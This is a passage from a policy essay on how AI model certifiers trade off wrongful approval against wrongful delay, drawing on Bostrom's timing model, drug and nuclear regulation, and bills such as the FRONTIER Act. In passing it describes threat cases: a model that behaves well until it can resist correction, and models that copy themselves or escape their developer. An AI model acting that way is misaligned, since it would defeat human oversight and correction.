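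Whether the ceiling on an official's punishment is low enough to matter depends on how much blame he expects for delay. If that blame would be as bad for him as one miserable week, a punishment 999 times as bad would be about nineteen miserable years, which a court could impose. If he expects no blame for delay, he refuses everything, however low the ceiling. The argument is persuasive for AI because rich developers and politicians worried about China could punish officials for delay. An official who might lose his job for refusing a model can't expect a punishment 999 times worse for approving it.

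The worst punishment officials actually face for a wrongful approval may also fall well short of ruin. No FAA official faced charges over the 737 MAX crashes. That is only one case, though, and the public might be far more vengeful after a disaster that killed millions.

### Companies that could never pay

Economists have studied a similar problem in "judgment-proof" companies, which lack the assets to pay for all the harm they might do. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insolvency limits these companies' liability. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million. It would turn down a $50 million precaution that eliminated the risk, even though the benefit to society would be twenty times the cost.

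Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies this to AI. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and he warns that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. No AI company could pay for damage on that scale, and once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the developer, a bigger one would cost it nothing more.

According to Trout, studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that companies behave this way. He also describes an opposite effect, in which a company likely to go bankrupt may find safety cheap because its victims might otherwise have collected the money it spends. But this effect matters little when the harm is improbable, as most catastrophes are.

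The comparison with officials is imperfect because a company keeps the profit from a risky product, whereas an official who approves one gains little except relief from complaints. Blame for delay also has a limit. An official can lose his job only once, however many people die while waiting for a model, so he may be insensitive to the size of either error. A company that holds back a product loses more the more valuable the product is. Shareholders can also spread their money over many companies so that one bankruptcy hurts them little, but an official has only one career and may try very hard to protect it. The evidence about polluters makes a limit on blame plausible but doesn't show how low it would be for a certifier.

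### Disasters that bring no blame

The ceiling argument assumes that somebody punishes the official, but nobody would be left to do so after human extinction. Suppose half of the disasters that a model might cause would leave no survivors. The punishment the official expects for a wrongful approval then falls from 9 to 4.5, and his threshold rises from 10% to 18%. If every possible disaster meant extinction, fear of blame would give him no reason to refuse. He would presumably still want to avoid his own death, but a purely selfish official would count extinction as one death, while society would lose about 8 billion people.

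A catastrophe may also be unlikely to happen while the official is in office. Suppose each approval carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and he approves four models. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.99⁴, or 96%, whereas he takes blame for delay every time he refuses. If 25 officials in succession each approve four such models, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%, yet almost all of the officials will have retired with clean records.

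The rarity of disasters can mislead officials about their expected punishment, because people often judge by what has happened to their colleagues. An official who multiplied the punishment by its probability wouldn't make this mistake. FDA reviewers had the example of thalidomide, but reviewers of AI models might go for years seeing officials suffer for delays and never for approvals. And if a disaster came after an official had left, it might be too late to punish him.

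The law professor Jonathan Wiener (2016) calls the neglect of rare catastrophes a "tragedy of the uncommons" and attributes it partly to the difficulty of imagining a danger that nobody remembers. The public tends to worry more than experts about familiar risks, but less than experts about rare catastrophes. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* gives the example of nuclear weapons. Many people believe that these weapons make major wars less frequent, but would lead to a far worse war if deterrence ever failed. Few people alive have experienced nuclear war, so that danger gets too little attention. A certifier under pressure to approve could make a similar choice, avoiding a complaint every few months by accepting a small chance of something much worse.

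A wrongful approval may also be impossible to correct. Tabarrok argued that mistaken drug approvals get corrected and mistaken refusals almost never do. The opposite could be true for a model capable of causing a catastrophe. If criminals have copied it, or it has copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control, withdrawing approval achieves nothing, whereas a certifier can end a delay at any time. This increases the harm from a wrongful approval and strengthens the case for caution. Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty about the size of the risk. That inability also means that a certifier trying to learn from its mistakes would hear mainly about its delays and become more lenient, just as a drug agency that hears mainly about bad drugs becomes stricter.

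Some harmful models can be recalled. Anthropic shut down Fable, and a developer could do the same with a model that proved too useful for fraud. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because some people may die while waiting.

### Officials who fear the catastrophe itself

Most people who took such a job would badly want to avoid a catastrophe, not just the blame for one, and even a weak concern for society's losses makes a large difference. An official who gives those losses a weight of 10% and his own blame a weight of 90% acts on a ratio of 0.1 × 999 + 0.9 × 9 = 108. This lowers his threshold from 10% to 0.9%, which is still nine times too high but removes most of the laxity. With equal weights, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Concern for society's losses has much less effect when the two errors do equal harm, since equal weights then move the threshold only from 10% to 17%.

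This is probably the best reply to the ceiling argument, but it assumes that the official's concern grows in proportion to the harm. Wiener lists "mass numbing" among the causes of neglect, meaning that people do not feel a thousand times worse about a thousand times as many deaths. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) suggests another obstacle, using an economic model of people who care about their descendants. Having children partly makes up for the risk of their own death, but not for the risk of extinction. So people who come to think extinction more likely should become more impatient, and therefore less willing to make sacrifices now to prevent it later. This result is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on regulators.

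Fear of smaller disasters could deter some approvals that fear of extinction doesn't. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing extinction and a 15% chance of causing a lesser disaster, such as a long power cut, for which the public would blame the certifier. Considering only the lesser disaster, an official with a blame ratio of 9 expects blame of 0.15 × 9, or 1.35, from approval and 0.85 from refusal. He therefore refuses, which also spares the public the risk of extinction. An actual disaster could raise the blame for wrongful approval for many years, as thalidomide did.

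That protection fails if the most dangerous models aren't the ones that cause small accidents. A model that had learned to behave well until it was powerful enough to resist correction might have an excellent record. The protection also depends on people blaming the certifier for small incidents, and after the break-ins of summer 2026 people mainly blamed the developers.

### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk

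With a harm ratio of 999, a wrongful delay is a minor loss compared with a catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that for people now alive, the delay could be the larger loss. He considers the possibility that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some such advance everyone now alive will die too. He therefore compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

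In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *p* as the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

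(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *p* is below 97%.

Bostrom's calculation applies the approval threshold again. The average person loses 40 years of life from a wrongful approval and 1,360 from a wrongful delay, so the harm ratio is only 0.03. The ratio is this low even for human extinction because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and they have few years to lose compared with what they might gain.

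The 97% threshold depends heavily on the size of that gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. Even with the full 1,400 years, it falls to 44% if people discount future years at 3% a year, because most of the extra life is far in the future.

Bostrom then lets humanity launch later, while research makes the technology safer. Each year of waiting means more deaths from ordinary causes but a lower risk of catastrophe. Let *m*₀ be the annual risk of death before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one, 1/1,400. Let *r* be the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. His equations imply that the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

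(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk is already lower than this, there is no reason to wait. The table applies the formula without discounting.

| Fall in risk each year | Launch when risk is at or below | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% | Best delay if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
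| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when research achieves a moderate amount, because waiting isn't worthwhile if it achieves little and is soon over if it achieves a lot. The second column matters more for a certifier, since it shows that the 97% figure applies only if waiting achieves nothing. If the risk halves every year, a certifier who cares only about people now alive should not allow the launch until the risk falls to 3.4%.

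Other assumptions change the delays without changing this pattern. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 11.3 years when people discount the future at 3%. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the delay falls to 6.7 years. It goes back up to 8.4 years if people value each extra year less the more years they have, which makes them less willing to gamble the life they already have.

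Safety research may not progress steadily, though. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have built a system, when they can study that system and use it in their research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year that is slower but still fast. The best pause would therefore come between finishing the system and releasing it widely, and would often last between a few months and a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A certifier who agreed would let developers train a model quickly and then hold it back for testing, much as the FDA does with a finished drug. The length of the pause would depend on the test results.

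His model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. A constant 1/40 annual risk of death would mean about 200 million deaths a year among the world's 8 billion people, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people are young enough to be more likely to survive a year's wait than the model assumes. With the lower death rate, a certifier who expects the catastrophic risk to fall by 10% a year should wait until it reaches about 6%, rather than 19%.

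Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists ways a real pause could go wrong. A pause that came too early might discredit later ones, and one that covered only some countries or exempted the military could move the work to less careful people. A temporary pause might also become permanent if the people in charge are never very old or very ill, since each new group may prefer to wait a little longer. He thinks rules that let developers proceed once they meet a safety standard might be better in theory than a ban, but that the standard could be hard to write precisely enough.

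### Whose lives count

Most of the critics objected to leaving out future generations. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the omission very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that if those people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

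Counting future people changes the result. Suppose that for every person now alive there would be 100 future people, each living 80 years whether or not superintelligence arrives. Extinction would then mean losing 8,040 years of life per living person instead of 40, and the threshold in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 14%. With 10,000 future people for every living one, it would fall below 0.2%.

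Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the narrower view as the whole truth about ethics, but that it might be part of the truth and so was worth exploring. Häggström expected this kind of defence and considers it evasive. He worries that policymakers will remember the recommendation to hurry and forget the assumptions behind it.

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, defends the focus on the living. He argues that policy should usually aim to benefit the billions of people alive today and those who will soon exist, and that highly speculative effects millions of years from now shouldn't lead us to give their interests almost no weight. Some evidence suggests that most people agree with him. Birth rates are falling, political debates are mostly about the living, and governments run up debts that later generations will have to pay. On the other hand, governments plan to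 contain nuclear waste for centuries, and people can care less about future generations than about their own but still care whether future generations exist.

Barnett gives a good reason not to let guesses about the distant future overrule everything else. If he is right, the choice between launching now and never launching looks much as Bostrom describes it. Counting one future person for each person now alive lowers the threshold only from 97% to 92%. The case for a threshold near zero in that choice therefore depends on giving a lot of weight to people in the distant future.

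Other critics accepted the focus on living people but thought Bostrom had misjudged what those people want. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, arguing that old people who would delay AI for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance young people who would speed it up for their parents' sake. But his calculation leaves out many people's wish for humanity to continue after everyone they know is dead.

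Another critic pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that he used the 97% figure only to show when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

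The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome, although a badly controlled superintelligence might keep people alive in misery. And it gives no probability that medicine could greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that good anti-ageing treatments would make longer delays worthwhile, since more people would survive to see a safer launch, but he says progress has been slow so far.

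### What a delay has to achieve

A certifier will rarely have to choose between approving a model now and never approving it. The waiting period in Amodei's proposal would be 60 to 90 days at first, and for a delay that short, the far future matters less than whether the delay makes the model safer.

Suppose, generously to those who want speed, that a new model would end all deaths from ordinary causes if it worked. A 90-day delay would then cost about 15 million lives, or 0.19% of the people now alive. Call this share *d*, and let *q* be the fraction of the risk of extinction that the delay removes. If the certifier approves now, the expected share of people who survive is 1 − *p*. If it waits, the share is (1 − *d*)(1 − (1 − *q*)*p*). Approving now saves more people when

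*p* < *d* / (*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)).

If 90 days of work would remove the whole risk, the threshold is 0.19%, which corresponds to a harm ratio of about 520. That ratio is close to the 999 in the ceiling example, and it counts only people who are already alive. The table compares the best threshold with those of two officials who care only about blame.

| Share of the risk that 90 days would remove | Best threshold | Official with a blame ratio of 9 (approves up to 10%) | Official with a blame ratio of 99 (approves up to 1%) |
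|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | Too cautious | Too cautious |
| 10% | 1.9% | Too lax | Too cautious |
| 100% | 0.19% | Too lax | Too lax |

The ceiling on blame does the most damage when waiting would help the most. An official whose blame ratio can't rise above 9 is about fifty times too lax if a 90-day delay would make the model completely safe. But if the delay would barely improve the model's safety, the same official is too cautious, and raising the ceiling would make him even more cautious.

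These errors affect only models whose risk lies between the two thresholds, so their importance depends on how dangerous the models are. Ben Gil Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, who gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event. Amodei has put the risk at 10–25%, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at more than 50%.

Those estimates are for AI as a whole, but a certifier would judge one model at a time. If a total risk of 5% were spread evenly over twenty approvals, each would carry a risk of about 0.26%. If the total were 25%, each would carry about 1.4%. An official with a 10% threshold would approve all twenty models in either case without knowingly exceeding his limit. In the 5% case, a 90-day delay for each model would save lives on balance if it removed at least three-quarters of that model's risk. In the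 25% case, removing 13% of each model's risk would be enough.

Several of these assumptions favour approval. The calculation assumes that the model would end ordinary death on the day of its release, which is unlikely, and it gives no weight to future generations. Changing either assumption would lower the best threshold and make the official with a blame ratio of 9 look more lax. Competition could have the opposite effect. If a foreign developer were about to release an equally dangerous model, 90 days of extra work on the American one might remove very little of the world's risk. If the foreign developer were less careful, the delay might even increase that risk.

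## Ways to make a certifier answer for both errors

Because the best approval threshold depends heavily on what a delay would achieve, a reform that only makes officials bolder or more timid will improve some decisions and worsen others. A better reform would hold officials accountable for both wrongful approval and wrongful delay, roughly in proportion to the harm. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, so most experience with such reforms comes from drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

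### What happens when time runs out

If a certifier hasn't decided by the review deadline, the product goes ahead under default release and stays off the market under default refusal. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy recommends default release for the government's review of AI models. Officials could hold a model past the deadline only by invoking a specific legal power and stating their grounds. She points out that in the GPT-5.6 case nobody had defined when the 30 days began, what justified an extension or what happened at the end.

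Default release makes delay harder for officials, who can no longer hold a product back by doing nothing. It also lets a product through without anyone's signature. Take the official who expects a punishment of 9 for a wrongful approval and 1 for a wrongful delay, and suppose people blame him half as much for an error he makes by letting time run out. Under default release, his punishment for a wrongful silent approval is 4.5, and his approval threshold, the highest probability of the product being unsafe at which he still lets it through, rises from 10% to 18%. Under default refusal, his punishment for a wrongful silent delay is 0.5, and the threshold falls to 5%.

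The better default for society depends on the harm ratio. Suppose that 5% of the models still undecided at the deadline would do more harm than good. If the two errors are equally bad, releasing an undecided model has an expected loss of 0.05, and refusing it has an expected loss of 0.95. If wrongful release is 99 times as bad as wrongful refusal, the expected loss from release rises to 4.95, while the loss from refusal stays at 0.95. The undecided models are also probably riskier than average, because reviewers settle the easy cases first. And a certifier that refuses a model at the deadline can approve it a month later, so default refusal often forfeits a month of benefits rather than all of them. Default release is therefore better for generic drugs, but not for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

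*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models much as regulators approve aircraft, says that the 1938 American drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to turn down an unsafe drug. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide under that rule by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. An official could have held up a good drug in the same way.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would allow the release of AI models by default but let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. These limits would prevent a suspension from continuing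 just because officials neglected to review it. But the suspension of a dangerous model would also lapse if officials failed to act in time, and officials in a hurry may miss risks, as the safety problems of drugs approved just before their deadlines suggest.

### Reasons and appeals

De Mooy wants every review to end in one of five ways: approval, approval with conditions, limited release, a fixed-length delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. Officials would explain the decision in writing, and the developer could appeal to another part of the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could demand a quick hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

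These rights raise the expected punishment for wrongful delay, because a developer can expose a bad reason. They do little about wrongful approval, because the developer won't appeal against an approval and the people at risk may not know about it. Developers will also appeal against refusals that were right, so part of the pressure works like *W*, the penalty for withholding any product, good or bad. An appeal may also come too late. Fable was back on sale in less than three weeks, and few court cases are decided that quickly.

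When a certifier gives written reasons only for refusals, requiring them for approvals too would help restore the balance. The FDA has had the opposite problem with drugs. It has long published its reviewers' reports on the drugs it approves, but it generally kept its refusal letters confidential until it began releasing them in 2025. Before then, outsiders could scrutinize the reasoning behind an approval but usually had only the company's account of a refusal.

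### Counting the delays

De Mooy also asks for yearly statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless lawmakers renewed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report.

Publishing these figures raises the blame for all delay, and the FDA's response to its deadlines shows that officials react when outsiders can see how late they are. But a table of waiting times doesn't show which delays were wrongful and which were useful. Suppose a certifier holds ten models, each with a 10% chance of a serious flaw. There is a 35% chance that none has one, and the certifier will then appear to have delayed all ten for nothing, even though holding them was the right decision at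 a harm ratio of 99.

The figures can also leave out most of the delay. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main costs of approval regulation come from the experiments a company must do before the agency's decision, not from the decision itself. If a developer spends six months on required tests and the certifier then decides in 30 days, the statistics will record a delay of only 30 days. They should count delay from the date the developer would otherwise have released the model, although developers would be tempted to claim an early date. Publishing what was found during each hold and what approved models later did would also help readers judge both kinds of error.

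### Publishing what delay costs

A certifier could also publish an estimate of how much the public loses from each month of delay, alongside its estimate of the risk. Journalists and legislators could then ask about the delay even when nobody can name a victim. Officials would face more blame for long delays of valuable products, but could use the estimate to defend a delay when the public loses little by waiting.

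The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes close to requiring the calculation. Under its text, private verifiers would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A verifier can't judge that without some estimate of the benefits. But the test compares using the model with not using it, so a model can pass even if another month's work would remove most of its risk with little loss. The loss from a month's delay is a more useful figure than the model's total value.

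Under its "backfit" rule, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must generally show that a new requirement for an existing plant adds enough safety to justify the cost, including the cost of shutting the plant down or delaying construction. The rule exempts changes needed to give the public adequate protection. Officials therefore don't have to weigh the cost when they think the danger is unacceptable, which is also when misjudging the danger would be most expensive.

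The estimates could be badly wrong. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says that regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution. That figure depends on how many reactors companies would otherwise have built and how much coal those reactors would have replaced. For AI, the developer would know most about a model's value and have the strongest reason to exaggerate it. The developer would also be tempted to count its lost sales, even when customers could buy a similar model from a rival. An independent office should make the estimate, using a method it has chosen before anyone knows which model is under review.

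### Approval in stages

Under staged approval, a certifier allows limited use of a product, watches what happens, then expands the permission or withdraws it. This mostly limits the harm an error can do, rather than changing the blame for it. A faulty product can usually hurt far fewer people if only 2% of customers have it, and if the product is sound, some of the people who would benefit get it early.

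Aviation regulators have used this method for decades. In 1985 the FAA began letting some twin-engined airliners fly up to two hours from the nearest suitable airport, and a few years later it extended the limit to three hours for airlines with good records. If engines had failed more often than expected, the FAA could have gone back to the shorter limit. The same approach suits an AI model whose likely harm is fraud or bad medical advice, because the developer can find and fix the fault.

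Staged approval works less well if the first stage can't be undone. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island ran at low power in the 1980s while its owner waited for permission to operate fully. It never went into commercial service, but the tests had made the reactor radioactive, so workers had to dismantle a contaminated plant. A training run can have the same problem. Thieves might steal the finished model from the developer's computers, or the model might escape. Limiting the number of customers doesn't prevent either, because both can happen before the model has any customers.

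*Certified Safe* would put the first stage of certification before training. The developer would tell the regulator what it planned to train and how capable it expected the model to be, and the two would agree on security measures. During training, they would settle what requirements the model had to meet before release. But the paper lists secret internal use of models as one of the proposal's main difficulties.

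A limited release can also become permanent, because customers who depend on a product will protest if the certifier takes it away, as Duchenne families and Fable's users did. The certifier could reduce this pressure by announcing in advance which results would end the trial. It should also publish how it chooses the early customers. De Mooy says about 100 organisations had access under the government's arrangements in August 2026, with no published criteria for selecting them.

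### Protection from dismissal

These remedies either increase the punishment for one error or reduce the damage from the other. Protecting officials from dismissal reduces the threat of punishment for both errors, so nobody has to know in advance which way the officials are biased.

Suppose an official faces blame of 9 for wrongful approval and 1 for wrongful delay, and also cares about society's losses a tenth as much as society does. If the two errors do equal harm, his approval threshold is 10.8%, and halving all the blame raises it to 11.5%. If wrongful approval does 99 times as much harm, his threshold is 5.5%, and halving the blame lowers it to 4%. Both changes bring him closer to the threshold that is best for society, but not by much, because he still cares mostly about himself. Protection from blame also can't help much if the official has poor judgement. It would have made the FDA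 official who blocked heart drugs harder to remove.

The protection may not hold either, and dismissals in 2025 would give an AI certifier reason to doubt it. That year Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, who sued on the ground that their removal was unlawful (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025, *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*). In June he also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

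Amodei asked in June 2026 for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would give the final decision to a federal judge, whom the president can't dismiss. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the Commerce Department would ask a court to block a dangerous model, with support from an independent evaluator. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him and rejects the bill as much too weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more sympathetic. In a comment in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said weaker emergency powers might make sense to someone who feared that a president would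 use them against a company he disliked.

But the judge would protect the public only from wrongful delay, by refusing to block a good model. He couldn't block a bad model unless the department asked him to, and officials afraid of angering the White House could choose not to ask.

### Reviewing approvals that turned out well

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when they know what the decision-maker knew at the time. Psychologists call this outcome bias. It is especially misleading when disasters are rare, because even a reckless approval usually turns out fine.

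A review board could instead examine a random sample of approvals and refusals, without knowing how they turned out, and judge whether the evidence justified them. This would get round the ceiling on punishment. The official in the earlier example approved a model with a 5% chance of catastrophe because he expected 0.45 units of blame for approving it and 0.95 for refusing it. An extra penalty of just over 0.5 units for an unjustified approval would change his mind. If the board examined only one decision in five, the penalty would have to be just over 2.5 units, still far less than the 9 he would face after a disaster. The board could also act while he was still in office.

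The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general once investigated a decision that had not led to an accident. In late 2001 the commission's staff wanted to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year to look for cracks, but the commission let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision. The commission's chairman disputed this. The review still depended on the outcome, though, since nobody would have ordered it if the lid had been sound.

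The FRONTIER Act would make private verifiers answer for wrongful approval but not for wrongful delay. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to have adequate protection, whether or not they had caused a disaster. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended a remedy, and that the developer had ignored the advice. The Act lists six grounds for revoking a licence, and delaying a good model without reason isn't one of them. Verifiers would therefore have an incentive to report every fault they could imagine. A board that reviewed unnecessary warnings as well as missed dangers would correct this, provided that its members didn't share the verifiers' mistaken beliefs about how dangerous the models were.

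### One model under two designs

Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of a flaw that would cause a $500 billion disaster in general use, so the expected harm is $10 billion. Each month without the model costs the public $1 billion. Each month of testing and repair halves the remaining risk.

Under default release after one month, the public loses $1 billion from the delay and faces $5 billion of expected harm, a total of $6 billion. Under staged approval with default refusal, the certifier lets a few customers use the model after the first month, which provides 40% of the benefits of general release and creates a tenth of the risk. General release follows after two more months of testing. The delay then costs $2.2 billion, the limited release adds $0.5 billion of expected harm and the general release adds $1.25 billion, for a total of just under $4 billion.

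Staged approval is cheaper only if the certifier makes the decisions. If it did nothing for six months before approving general release, the total cost, including expected harm, would be about $6.2 billion, slightly more than releasing the model after one month. Published estimates would help outsiders see when to complain, since a second month of full delay costs $1 billion and removes $2.5 billion of expected harm, but a fourth costs the same and removes only about $0.6 billion.

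The better design also changes with the size and source of the danger:

| Danger | Default release after one month | Limited release after one month, general release after three |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion disaster, less likely with few customers | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| $50 billion disaster, less likely with few customers | $1.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $500 billion disaster, equally likely with few customers | $6 billion | $7.2 billion |

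With the smaller disaster, two more months of restrictions cost more than they save. In the last case, the limited release exposes the public to the full $5 billion of remaining risk, and the restrictions only add to the cost. If the model could escape or be stolen as soon as training ended, both designs would start too late, and the certifier would have to decide before training began.
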